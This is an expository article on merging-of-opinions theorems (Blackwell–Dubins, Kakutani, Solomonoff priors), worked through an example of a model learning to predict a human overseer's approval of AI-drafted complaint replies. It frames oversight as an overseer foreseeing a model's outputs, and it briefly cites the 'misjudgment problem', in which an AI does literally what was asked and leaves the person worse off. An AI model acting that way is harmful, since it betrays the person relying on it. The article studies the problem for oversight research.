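# When repeated human feedback brings an AI's predictions of human judgments into line with the human's own

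## The question and its setting

Merging of opinions, a topic in probability theory and statistics, concerns two forecasters who begin with different beliefs, watch the same events, and end up making nearly the same predictions. Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee this and examples in which it fails. The topic matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on human feedback. A person judges one output after another, and a learned model adjusts its predictions of those judgments. The person usually has expectations about their own future judgments too, so the person and the model are two forecasters observing the same data. When must the model's predictions come to match the person's, and what is still missing if they match only weakly?

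### An overseer, a model and a series of verdicts

Suppose an AI system drafts replies to customer complaints. An employee, the overseer, reads each draft and approves or rejects it, and the series of drafts is long enough to treat as endless. Before each draft arrives, the overseer has some expectation of approving it, and a learned model with access to every past verdict assigns its own probability to approval. Both forecasts change after each verdict.

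Three probability distributions describe this situation. H represents the overseer's beliefs and gives a probability to every event definable on the whole sequence of judgments, such as "the next draft passes" or "in the long run fewer than half of the drafts pass". M represents the model's beliefs about the same events. T is the distribution that actually produces the judgments. The overseer's taste, the overseer's tiredness and the quality of the drafts may all affect T, and neither the overseer nor the model has direct access to it.

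The case can use numbers from a coin-flipping example in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations. Both forecasters assume that each draft passes independently at some fixed but unknown rate p. Each starts with a prior, which is a distribution over p held before any verdict. The overseer expects to be lenient and has a prior with density 8p⁷, which gives the first draft an 8/9 chance of approval, or about 0.89. The model's prior is the mirror image, with density 8(1 − p)⁷, which gives a chance of 1/9, or about 0.11.

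Conditioning on data means keeping only the sequences that fit the verdicts seen so far and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. M gives probability 1/9 to an approval on the first draft and 1/45 to approvals on the first two, so after the first approval, the model's probability of a second is 1/45 divided by 1/9, or 1/5. In this case, after n verdicts with k approvals, the overseer's forecast for the next draft is (8 + k)/(9 + n) and the model's is (1 + k)/(9 + n).

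The theorems mostly measure how far apart the two are by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and 1 when some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. For the next verdict alone, it is the difference between the two forecasts, but it can be much larger for the whole future because the forecasters can disagree about many more events. The table follows the two forecasters when T passes each draft with probability 0.65, and its last row uses QuantEcon's simulated run.

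| Verdicts seen | Approvals | Overseer's forecast | Model's forecast | Distance on the next verdict | Distance on the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 | about 0.5 |
| 600 | 386 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The 0.99 in the top row comes from the event "in the long run fewer than half of the drafts pass", which has probability 255/256 under the model's prior and 1/256 under the overseer's. How closely the two agree after feedback depends a good deal on how much of the future their predictions have to cover. After 600 verdicts they are almost indistinguishable on the next draft, but they still differ by 0.23 on whether the long-run rate lies above roughly 0.64, because 600 verdicts are too few to determine the rate that precisely.

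### Agreement, prediction and correctness

In this example, the share of approvals converges to 0.65 by the law of large numbers, and both forecasts converge with it, so H, M and T come together on the next verdict. The people who set up such a system might want any of three things from it, which is easy to overlook when everything converges. The first is *agreement*, where the model's forecasts match the overseer's (M near H). The second is *prediction*, where the model's forecasts match the verdicts the overseer goes on to give (M near T). The third is *correctness*, where the overseer approves the good drafts and rejects the bad ones.

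Each can hold without the other two. For example, the overseer might expect to pass the next draft with probability 0.9, but because they are tired and irritable, the actual probability is 0.6.

| What holds | H | M | T | The verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Half of the approved drafts contain a factual error |
| Prediction only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Half of the approved drafts contain a factual error |
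| Correctness only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | The overseer passes exactly the accurate drafts |

A model's predictions (M) can be close to both the overseer's expectations (H) and the overseer's behaviour (T) only if the overseer predicts their own behaviour fairly well. This follows from the triangle inequality for total variation distance, by which the distance from H to T is at most the distance from H to M plus the distance from M to T. In the table, H and T are 0.3 apart on the next verdict, so M must be at least 0.15 from one of them.

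What people say they will do is often a poor guide to what they do. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight language models predict the choices of 42 people in a repeated game resembling the prisoner's dilemma. The players could talk with an AI opponent before every round, and many announced their next choice. When a player announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, the models gave that choice an average probability of 0.69 with the dialogue and 0.13 without it. Players kept their word in 40% of these cases, so the dialogue moved the models from underestimating that rate to overestimating it.

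This barely showed in overall accuracy. On rounds with an announcement, accuracy rose only from 0.73 to 0.74 when the models received the dialogue, because a rise from 0.76 to 0.95 on kept statements offset a fall from 0.65 to 0.17 on broken ones. An announcement in such a game is only a rough stand-in for H, because the player may be trying to win the opponent's cooperation and may not intend to keep the promise. An overseer forecasting their own verdicts has less reason to bluff. Still, the study measured a case in which following what people say differs from predicting what they do.

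Correctness is a different kind of goal, because the three distributions, H, M and T, describe only which verdicts the overseer gives. A careful overseer and a careless one could leave the same record of approvals and rejections, and a model that conditions on that record would reach the same posterior in both cases. Learning whether the verdicts are right requires information from elsewhere, for instance from checking a sample of the drafts against the facts.

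### Where the question comes from

Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea that shared data gradually removes disagreement to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In 1937, de Finetti considered two forecasters of a yes-or-no sequence who both regard the order of past outcomes as irrelevant, as the overseer and the model above do. He had to exclude forecasters who start out nearly certain of the rate of yes outcomes, because they hardly learn from the data.

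The American statistician Leonard Savage used the idea in defending personal probability, the view that a probability expresses one person's degree of belief. Critics objected that science needs standards on which all reasonable people agree. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage answered that evidence alone produces much of this agreement.

A simplified version of the complaints case shows the mechanism. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the overseer passes 80% of drafts or that the overseer passes 60%. The overseer starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the 80% hypothesis, and the model starts with odds of 1 to 9. Each approval multiplies both forecasters' odds by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. If 80 of the first 100 drafts pass, both forecasters' odds grow by a factor of about 9,400, to about 85,000 to 1 for the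 overseer and about 1,000 to 1 for the model. The odds still differ by the original factor of 81, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.99999 and 0.999, a difference that would affect hardly any decision.

*An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (2012) reduces Savage's result to the conditions that the forecasters agree on which hypotheses have probability zero and on how probable each hypothesis makes each observation. Savage's own summary was that the evidence will almost surely bring close together "any two opinions, provided that neither is extreme in a technical sense". He added that the opinions become similar but never the same. He also cautioned that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however extensive, there are typically pairs of opinions that it cannot be expected to reconcile, even though neither opinion is extreme in any precise sense.

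Savage's second condition looks hard for a person and a neural network to meet, because they hardly share a list of hypotheses, let alone the probabilities that go with each. The theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 needs no such list and works directly with distributions over sequences, such as H and M. This is one reason it became the standard result.

David Johnston applied that theorem to AI safety in 2022, in *When can a mimic surprise you?*, and later described the difficulty it might address as the misjudgment problem. In this problem, a person hands a task to a powerful AI system because they expect a good outcome, but a better forecaster would have foreseen a bad one. The system might, for example, do literally what was asked and leave the person worse off. The harm comes from the gap between what the person expects the system to do and what it will do. Johnston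 proposes closing this gap with shared data. If a system generates its outputs by sampling from its own predictions, and those predictions have merged with the person's, then the person can foresee the outputs.

The complaints case shows why agreement is the goal that matters here. If the company retired the overseer and had the model issue verdicts by sampling from M, an overseer whose H was close to M would predict those verdicts well, even if H had poorly predicted the overseer's own past behaviour. Sampling verdicts would be an odd way to handle complaints, but systems that write text by sampling work on the same principle. Agreement between H and M doesn't ensure that customers receive accurate replies.

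### Two routes to agreement

Philosophers call the hope behind this question the "optimistic thesis about learning", which holds that rational agents who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), a study of persuasion in online debates, takes the phrase from earlier work and sets out two theorems that support a Bayesian account of agreement. The theorems start from nearly opposite assumptions, and QuantEcon draws the same contrast.

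In one case, the forecasters have different priors and see the same data. The overseer and the model described so far are an example, since one is lenient, the other is strict, and they share a log of verdicts. This is also the setting of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a version for two people watching repeated tosses of a coin. If their priors over the coin's bias agree on which sets of values have probability zero, they eventually assign similar probabilities to all future events.

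Freeborn and colleagues doubt that shared evidence reliably brings people into agreement. Their example is the September 2018 United States Senate hearing where Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of people in a national poll were unsure whom to believe. Some days after it, only 22% were unsure, but 73% of Democrats now believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In the formal models Freeborn and colleagues built, people who agree about how reliable the evidence is can still move apart on a particular claim because they interpret the evidence through different background beliefs.

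This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns an endless sequence of data and forecasts of later data in the same sequence. A hearing lasts a day, and the disputed fact lies in the past, so more testimony may never settle it. The overseer's case is more favourable in that respect, since the next verdict always arrives and both sides see it. But the example still gives reason to doubt that a short stretch of feedback will achieve much, or that agreement about verdicts will extend to the reasons behind them.

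The other route starts from a shared prior and different private data. Suppose the overseer and the model both begin by treating every approval rate as equally likely, and each then receives ten verdicts hidden from the other. The overseer's ten include eight approvals, for a forecast of 0.75, and the model's include five, for a forecast of 0.5. If each receives the other's forecast and the number of verdicts behind it, both can calculate that the pooled record is 13 approvals in 20. Both forecasts then become 14/22, or about 0.64, without either side sharing its individual verdicts. The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann proved the general result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those posteriors must be equal, even when they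 rest on "quite different information".

Exchanging forecasts can work quickly, but it requires a person and a trained network to share a common prior, which is a strong assumption. Learning from a common record tolerates large initial differences but may need a very long record. Real oversight fits neither case exactly. Both the overseer and the model see the verdicts, but the overseer also reads the drafts and has years of experience with customers, while the model may have trained on text that the overseer never saw.

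## When two priors are compatible

Two forecasters who see the same record do not always come to agree. Suppose the overseer is certain that each draft passes independently with probability 2/3, while the model is certain that the probability is 1/3. Because both are certain of the rate, no verdict changes either forecast, and they stay 1/3 apart forever. The lenient overseer and strict model of the earlier example started much further apart, at 0.89 and 0.11, yet their forecasts came together. The size of the initial gap is therefore a poor guide to whether forecasts will converge. Convergence depends on whether M assigns enough probability to the sequences that H allows, and mathematicians have several conditions for how much is enough.

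### Four conditions, from strongest to weakest

The conditions are easiest to compare using the likelihood ratio Y_t, which is M's probability of the first t judgments divided by H's. In the lenient-and-strict example, the first approval has probability 8/9 under H and 1/9 under M, so Y_1 is 1/8 after an approval and 8 after a rejection. The overseer's expected value for Y_1 is 8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 8 = 1, which is the ratio's starting value. At every later step, the overseer also expects the next value to equal the current one on average, which makes Y_t a martingale under H. Y_t can be thought of as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets according to M at odds the overseer considers fair, so the overseer expects the gambler to break even.

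*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the theory of learning agents, lists the conditions in order of strength. A statement holds "with H-probability one" if it holds on a set of sequences that has probability one under H.

| Condition | Definition | In terms of Y_t |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | M gives every finite sequence at least c times H's probability, for some fixed c above zero | Y_t never falls below c on any sequence |
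| Absolute continuity | Every event with probability zero under M has probability zero under H | With H-probability one, Y_t does not tend to zero |
| Weak dominance | With H-probability one, the log likelihood ratio grows more slowly than t | Y_t may tend to zero, but not exponentially fast |
| Local absolute continuity | Every finite sequence with probability zero under M has probability zero under H | With H-probability one, Y_t stays above zero at every step |

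All four are one-sided. A model may allow for things that the overseer has ruled out, but ruling out things that the overseer allows for causes problems. Roughly, absolute continuity leads to eventual agreement about the whole future, and weak dominance leads to agreement about the next judgments most of the time.

Dominance implies absolute continuity. If M gives every finite sequence at least c times the probability that H gives it, the same bound holds for every event, so any event with probability zero under M also has probability zero under H.

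The set of sequences on which Y_t ever falls below 1/1000 is at most 1/1000 as probable under M as under H, so its probability under M is at most 1/1000. The same argument works for any threshold, so M gives probability zero to the event that Y_t tends to zero. Under absolute continuity, H must give that event probability zero too. The converse also holds, so the two descriptions in the table are equivalent.

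A nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. Under absolute continuity this limit is also positive, so log Y_t converges to a finite number and (log Y_t)/t tends to zero, which is weak dominance. Weak dominance in turn implies local absolute continuity, because if M gave probability zero to a finite sequence that has positive probability under H, Y_t would fall to zero on that sequence and log Y_t to minus infinity.

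### Priors that meet one condition and fail a stronger one

The two certain forecasters, with rates of 2/3 and 1/3, meet only the weakest condition. Both give every sequence of t judgments a probability of at least (1/3)^t, so neither rules out any finite record. But each approval halves Y_t and each rejection doubles it. If drafts pass at the overseer's rate, 300 judgments will include about 200 approvals and 100 rejections, which leaves Y_t near 2^−100, or about 10^−30. The logarithm of Y_t falls in proportion to t, so weak dominance fails.

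These two priors are also singular, which means that some event, such as "in the long run, at most half of the drafts pass", has probability one under M and zero under H. No finite record can raise a probability of zero or lower a probability of one. *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (Zaffora Blando, 2022) points out that two singular priors that allow the same finite records therefore remain at total variation distance 1 however much data arrives.

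Weak dominance can hold without absolute continuity. Suppose the overseer is certain that the approval rate is 0.8, and the model starts with a uniform prior over all rates. The model then assigns probability 1/(t + 1) to each possible number of approvals from 0 to t. The overseer assigns some probability b to the number that occurs. Both divide these probabilities equally among the sequences with that many approvals, so Y_t is 1/((t + 1)b), which is at least 1/(t + 1). If exactly 80% of the drafts pass, Y_t is about 0.1 after 100 judgments and about 0.01 after 10,000. Y_t tends to zero, but far more slowly than an exponential.

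Absolute continuity fails here because the event "the long-run rate is exactly 0.8" is certain under H and has probability zero under M. QuantEcon makes the same point about any prior that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible rates. In the lenient-and-strict example, H and M are compatible with each other, but T, which passes drafts at a fixed rate of 0.65, is not absolutely continuous with respect to either, for the same reason.

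Leike's example of absolute continuity without dominance involves an overseer who approves with probability 2/3 until the first rejection and with probability 1/2 from then on. The model always assigns probability 1/2 to approval. Each approval before the first rejection multiplies Y_t by 3/4, so the ratio is down to 0.056 after ten approvals and approaches zero as the run continues. M therefore doesn't dominate H. Under H, however, the run ends with probability one. The first rejection multiplies Y_t by 3/2, and after that the forecasts are identical, so Y_t stays constant at a positive value.

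The lenient overseer and the strict model are another such pair. After ten approvals in a row, H's probability for the record is 19,448 times M's, and this factor grows without limit as the approvals continue. But if the long-run approval rate p is strictly between 0 and 1, Y_t converges to ((1 − p)/p)⁷, which is about 0.013 when p is 0.65.

### Kakutani's test

In 1948, Shizuo Kakutani published an exact test of compatibility for forecasters who treat the judgments as independent. *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* (2010) states it for coin tosses. Suppose H gives each approval probability 1/2, and M gives the t-th approval probability 1/2 + e_t and is never certain of a verdict. Then H and M agree on which events have probability zero if the sum of all the e_t² is finite, and are singular otherwise.

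The squares come from the expected value of √Y_t under H, which is a product with one factor for each judgment. Each factor is √(½(½ + e_t)) + √(½(½ − e_t)), or about 1 − e_t²/2 when e_t is small. The product has a positive limit exactly when the e_t² have a finite sum. If the limit is zero, Y_t tends to zero with H-probability one, and the priors are singular. If it is positive, Y_t converges to a limit whose expected value is still 1, and in QuantEcon's proof sketch, absolute continuity in both directions follows from this.

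The gap between the forecasts must therefore shrink fast enough. The table compares e_t = 1/(4t), whose squares have a finite sum, with e_t = 1/(4√t), whose squares do not. The typical value of Y_t is its geometric mean under H.

| Judgment number | M's forecast, gap 1/(4t) | Typical Y_t | M's forecast, gap 1/(4√t) | Typical Y_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.51 |
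| 10,000 | 0.500025 | 0.80 | 0.5025 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50000025 | 0.80 | 0.50025 | 0.16 |

With the larger gap, the two forecasts for the next judgment still converge, but the priors are singular. Over t judgments, M predicts about √t/2 more approvals than H, but √t/2 is also the standard deviation of the number of approvals, so the plain count never separates the two by more than about one standard deviation. A weighted score does separate them, although very slowly. It is a sum in which the k-th judgment counts as +1/√k if it is an approval and −1/√k if it is a rejection. The score after t judgments, divided by the natural logarithm of t, tends to 0 under H and to 1/2 under M.

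Two priors can be singular even when the sum of squared gaps grows very slowly. *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* uses a gap of 1/√(t ln t), for which the sum of squares grows like ln ln t, which is only about 3 when t is a billion. The sum is still infinite, so the priors are singular, but if the judgments follow M, Y_t grows more slowly than any power of t.

Forecasters who learn don't treat judgments as independent, because each judgment changes what they expect next. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses a more general test for this case, due to Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev. If both priors give every finite sequence a positive probability, H is absolutely continuous with respect to M exactly when, with H-probability one, the squared Hellinger distances between the two priors' successive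 forecasts of the next judgment have a finite sum. For forecasts that stay away from 0 and 1, these squared distances are of the same order as the squared differences between the forecasts.

This explains the earlier examples. The lenient and strict forecasts differ by 7/(9 + n) after n verdicts, and the squares of these differences have a finite sum. When the overseer is certain that the rate is 0.8 and the model has to estimate it, the model's error after n verdicts is typically of order 1/√n, because n verdicts determine a rate only to that precision. The squares are then of order 1/n, so their sum is infinite.

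### Securing compatibility by construction

A designer who can choose M can build in compatibility instead of testing for it afterwards. Suppose M is a weighted average of a list of hypotheses, where each hypothesis is a distribution over judgment sequences and has a positive weight. If H is on the list with weight 1/1000, M gives every sequence at least 1/1000 of the probability that H gives it. M therefore dominates H with c = 1/1000, and it dominates every other hypothesis on the list with c equal to that hypothesis's weight. The list can be countably infinite, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

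No single model M is compatible, in the sense of absolute continuity, with every overseer who approves at a fixed rate. Two overseers with different fixed rates are singular to each other, and to be compatible with both, M must give positive probability to each of their long-run rates. At most ten rates can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. M can therefore cover only countably many rates, but there are uncountably many between 0 and 1.

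Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious list in 1964. His prior gives a sequence the probability that a universal computer running a program generated by coin flips will produce output beginning with that sequence. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance, so simpler patterns receive more weight. Leike explains that the prior is equivalent to an average over every distribution that some program can approximate from below, and that it dominates every computable distribution. The constant c halves with each extra bit in the shortest description of H. For a description of 1,000 bits, c is around 10^−301, which is positive but too small to give a useful guarantee over any realistic number of judgments.

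Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, so no system can use it exactly. It also fails to dominate some simple overseers, such as one whose fixed approval rate r is a number that no program can calculate. It does weakly dominate this overseer, because it dominates every overseer whose fixed rate is a fraction, and there are fractions arbitrarily close to r. Leike discusses a computable substitute, the speed prior, which divides each program's contribution by its running time. The speed prior has a weaker guarantee. It weakly dominates the distributions that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

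### Agreeing on what counts as random

Zaffora Blando offers another way to describe compatible learners when programs can compute both H and M. It uses algorithmic randomness, a theory of what makes an individual sequence typical of a given distribution. In the best-known version, due to Per Martin-Löf, a test is a computable series of ever smaller sets of atypical sequences, the n-th with probability at most 2^−n. A sequence is random for the distribution if every test has at least one set that excludes it. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, every random sequence has a long-run rate of exactly 0.65. Only countably many tests exist, so the set of random sequences has probability one.

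If every sequence that is random for H is also random for M, then H is absolutely continuous with respect to M. To see why, suppose some event had probability zero under M but more than 1/10 under H. For each n, a computer search could then find a finite list of finite sequences whose total probability was below 2^−n under M and above 1/10 under H. These lists would form a test for M. The sequences that fail the test would have probability at least 1/10 under H, so some of them would be random for H but not for M, which contradicts the assumption.

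In Zaffora Blando's philosophical reading of this result, two learners who agree on which sequences are random expect the same large-scale regularities, because random sequences obey statistical laws in the long run even though they are unpredictable from one step to the next. The result also holds for several other standard definitions of randomness, but not for weak 1-randomness, which tests only laws that finitely many observations can confirm and doesn't guarantee a stable long-run rate.

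This helps in picturing compatibility but does not make it easier to obtain. Under Martin-Löf's definition, agreement about randomness is a strictly stronger condition than absolute continuity, because some pairs of computable priors satisfy absolute continuity but disagree about which sequences are random.

### Whether anyone can check

Local absolute continuity is the only one of the four conditions that is easy to confirm for a person and a neural network. If the network's output layer always gives every possible verdict positive probability, then M gives every finite record positive probability, and the condition holds whatever the overseer believes.

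No finite record can settle whether the stronger conditions hold, because they depend on the whole infinite sequence of judgments. In Kakutani's test, changing the first million gaps does not change whether the sum of squares is finite. Suppose the two forecasters agree exactly for a million judgments, after which H gives each approval probability 0.5 and M gives it 0.6 forever. They are singular despite their early agreement. If instead one gives each approval 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1 for a million judgments, and they agree exactly from then on, M even dominates H, though with an extremely small constant.

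A researcher could still ask the overseer for a forecast before every draft and add up the squared differences from the model's forecasts. It would be a bad sign if the sum kept growing in proportion to the number of drafts, but a sum that seems to have levelled off proves little. With the gap of 1/(4√t), the sum is about 0.90 after a million judgments and has grown by only 0.14 since judgment 100,000. At the millionth judgment the forecasts differ by 0.00025, and hardly anyone could state their expectations that precisely.

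Even with the forecasters' complete source code, no procedure can always determine whether they are compatible. Suppose H always assigns approval a probability of 1/2. M does the same while running another program in the background, but switches permanently to 0.6 if that program stops. H and M are compatible exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

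Absolute continuity can also fail for reasons with little practical importance. If a network rounds its forecasts to three decimal places and the overseer's forecast settles at 0.6504, the gap of 0.0004 never closes, so the squared gaps sum to infinity.

The construction with weighted hypotheses is more promising than checking, because it does not require writing down all of H. If the overseer states a forecast before each judgment, a designer can include "the judgments follow the overseer's stated forecasts" among the model's hypotheses, with a weight of, say, 1%. The combined model then dominates the distribution behind those forecasts with c = 0.01. This takes much of the overseer's time, and it helps only if the stated forecasts are the overseer's real ones. Game theorists say that such a model contains a grain of truth, which is harder to arrange when the overseer's judgments respond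 to the AI. The guarantee also holds only with H-probability one, so it can fail if the overseer predicts their own judgments badly. The data will then count against the added hypothesis, and the model may move away from the overseer's forecasts.

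## Agreement about the whole future: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for two forecasters to eventually agree about the rest of the future. If H is absolutely continuous with respect to M, then with H-probability one, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole remaining future goes to zero. Kalai and Lehrer named this strong merging in *Weak and strong merging of opinions* (1992).

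The whole remaining future includes tail events such as "the overseer approves infinitely often", which no finite run of judgments can settle. A small distance therefore means little disagreement about the next draft, the next thousand drafts or the long-run approval rate.

### Why the distance vanishes

The proof is easiest to follow using the inverse likelihood ratio Z_t = 1/Y_t, which is H's probability of the first t judgments divided by M's. Under absolute continuity, Z_t is a martingale under M and converges to a finite limit Z. H's probability of any event then equals M's expectation of Z multiplied by the event's indicator (1 if the event happens, 0 otherwise). In the lenient-and-strict example with a long-run approval rate of 0.65, Z is about 76, so the overseer's prior puts about 76 times as much weight on rates near 0.65 as the model's prior does.

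QuantEcon gives the rest of the argument in three steps.

1. *A formula for the distance.* Once both forecasters have conditioned on t judgments, the conversion factor for the remaining future is Z/Z_t. Total variation distance is half the average amount by which this factor differs from 1, so the distance is

   D_t = E_M[ |Z − Z_t| given the first t judgments ] / (2Z_t).

The numerator is the expected distance, under the model, between the ratio's current and eventual values. When this distance is small, the two forecasts are nearly the same.

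2. *The denominator stays away from zero.* Z_t converges to Z, and Z is positive with H-probability one. H's probability that Z = 0 is M's average of Z over the sequences where Z is zero, and that average is zero.

3. *The numerator goes to zero.* This does not follow immediately from the convergence of Z_t. The numerator averages over every future the model still allows, and a tiny chance of an enormous final ratio could keep the average up. The remedy is to split Z into a part capped at some large number K and the excess above K. The capped part can never move by more than K, and since it converges, its expected remaining movement vanishes. For the excess, the expected remaining movement is in the limit at most twice the excess itself. Z is finite, so on any given sequence the excess is zero once K is large enough.

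The numerator of the distance then goes to zero while the denominator has a positive limit, so the distance goes to zero. The proof uses absolute continuity at the start, because without it Z would not account for all of H's probability.

### Who expects to agree

The theorem requires compatibility in only one direction, and its conclusion also holds in only one direction. An exercise in QuantEcon's lecture illustrates this. Suppose the overseer treats every approval rate from 0 to ½ as equally likely and rules out higher rates, while the model treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then H is absolutely continuous with respect to M, but the reverse is false because the model gives probability ½ to rates that the overseer has ruled out.

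The overseer's posterior is the model's posterior with the rates above ½ removed, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future equals the model's current probability that the rate exceeds ½. This distance is about 0.02 after 40 approvals in 100 judgments and about 0.98 after 60. In the second case, the overseer's forecast for the next draft stays below 0.5 however many approvals follow. The overseer assigns probability one to their forecasts merging, but the model assigns it only probability ½. Both assign probability one to merging only if the absolute continuity is mutual, as it is for the lenient overseer and the strict model.

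Kalai and Lehrer also proved a converse. Suppose M gives positive probability to every finite record that has positive probability under H. If the two forecasts merge strongly with H-probability one, then H must be absolutely continuous with respect to M. To see why, suppose some event had probability zero under M and positive probability under H. M's probability of that event would stay at zero after every such record. But with H-probability one, if the event is true, H's probability of it tends to 1 as the judgments accumulate. The distance between the forecasts would then tend to 1 on a set of sequences with positive probability under H, so the forecasts would not merge on those sequences.

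For a model that never gives zero probability to a possible record, strong merging and absolute continuity are thus the same requirement, so no weaker condition can guarantee strong merging. Leike reports that if any model merges strongly with every overseer in some family, then a weighted average over a countable list drawn from that family does too, so designers need only consider building M this way. Leike also reports that averaging isn't necessary. After each judgment, a learner can instead pick the single hypothesis on its list that gives the shortest combined description of hypothesis and data, and forecast from it alone. If H is on the list, this learner merges strongly with H, even though its choice of hypothesis may keep changing forever.

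### The lenient overseer and the strict model

In the complaints example, the overseer's prior over the approval rate p is Beta(8, 1), and the model's is Beta(1, 8). After n judgments with k approvals, the posteriors are Beta(8 + k, 1 + n − k) and Beta(1 + k, 8 + n − k).

The distance between the two forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between these two posteriors. It can't be smaller, because the long-run approval rate of the future judgments determines p, so any disagreement about p is also a disagreement about the future. It can't be larger either, because the forecasters agree about what would follow from each value of p.

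After 600 judgments with 386 approvals, the posterior means are about 0.647 for the overseer and 0.635 for the model. The means, and so the forecasts for the next draft, differ by 7/609, or about 0.011. Each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the means are still 0.6 standard deviations apart. The overseer gives a probability of about 0.62 to a long-run approval rate above 0.641, while the model gives about 0.39, a difference of 0.23, which is the whole-future distance.

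With more data, the posterior means move closer together and each posterior narrows. The gap between the means shrinks like 1/n and the standard deviation like 1/√n, so the gap measured in standard deviations shrinks only like 1/√n. At an approval rate of 0.65, the distance is roughly 5.85/√n. The first three distances in the table are QuantEcon's exact averages, and the last comes from this formula.

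| Judgments | Gap on the next judgment | Average distance on the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |
| 340,000 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |

The gap on the next judgment falls to 0.01 after about 700 judgments, but the whole-future distance takes about 340,000 to fall that far. An overseer who judged one draft a minute for eight hours a day would take about 700 working days to make that many judgments. This is also an easy case, in which both forecasters have the right kind of hypothesis and only one number to learn.

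The forecasters' own priors imply an even longer wait. QuantEcon averages the distance over rates drawn from one forecaster's prior, and by symmetry it doesn't matter whose. The average is approximately 14.7/√n for large n, and is still about 0.135 after 10,000 judgments. The wait is long because the lenient overseer expects approval rates close to 1, and the strict model's prior gives those rates so little weight that the model needs a great many approvals before its predictions come close to the overseer's.

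### Whose probability one?

These calculations use T's approval rate, 0.65, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover. Both H and M give probability zero to a long-run rate of exactly 0.65, so the sequences that T produces all lie in the set the theorem leaves out. The forecasts converge anyway because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a fixed approval rate p, it implies that each posterior here comes close, in total variation, to the same normal distribution, with mean k/n and variance p(1 − p)/n, so the posteriors also approach each other.

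H and M do not merge strongly with T, however. T gives probability 1 to a long-run rate of exactly 0.65, while H and M always give it probability zero, so each stays at distance 1 from T. The model therefore comes to agree with the overseer about the whole future, but it predicts the overseer's behaviour well only for the judgments just ahead. Applying the theorem with T in place of H gives strong merging with T if T is absolutely continuous with respect to M. This holds, for example, if the model's prior gives positive weight to a rate of exactly 0.65.

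A badly calibrated overseer can cause a more serious failure. Suppose the overseer is certain that it will approve each draft with probability 0.9, and the model gives weight ½ to that hypothesis and spreads the other half evenly over all rates. M dominates H, so the theorem applies, and the overseer can be certain that the model's forecasts will converge to its own. If T's rate is 0.65 and the overseer approves 65 of the first 100 drafts, the odds against the overseer's hypothesis are close to a billion to one. The model forecasts 0.65 for the next draft, the overseer still forecasts 0.9, and their forecasts never converge. This is consistent with the theorem because the overseer gave this outcome probability zero.

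Philosophers have made the same complaint about Bayesian convergence results in general. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, quote John Earman's remark that the phrase "almost surely" "sometimes serves as a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". They also cite Clark Glymour's point that such theorems show only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it. A designer can learn more from the theorem about what the overseer ought to expect than about what will happen. It supports a forecast of actual agreement only to the extent that the overseer's beliefs about their own verdicts are sound.

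### No general rate

The square-root rate is specific to the example. For compatible forecasters in general, no number of judgments guarantees that the distance is small.

Suppose both forecasters treat every verdict as a fair coin toss, except that the overseer gives approval of draft 1,000,000 probability 0.9 and the model gives it 0.1. The overseer might, for example, know of a policy change that affects only that draft. M dominates H with constant c = 1/9, but the whole-future distance stays at 0.8 for the first 999,999 judgments and drops to zero after the next one. The same construction works for any other draft number, so knowing c does not limit how many judgments it may take for the forecasts to agree.

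Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, regards the theorem's lack of a convergence rate as a major weakness, and his own betting version shares it. Explicit bounds exist for forecasts of the next judgment alone. Vovk leaves connecting these bounds to results about the infinite future as an open problem.

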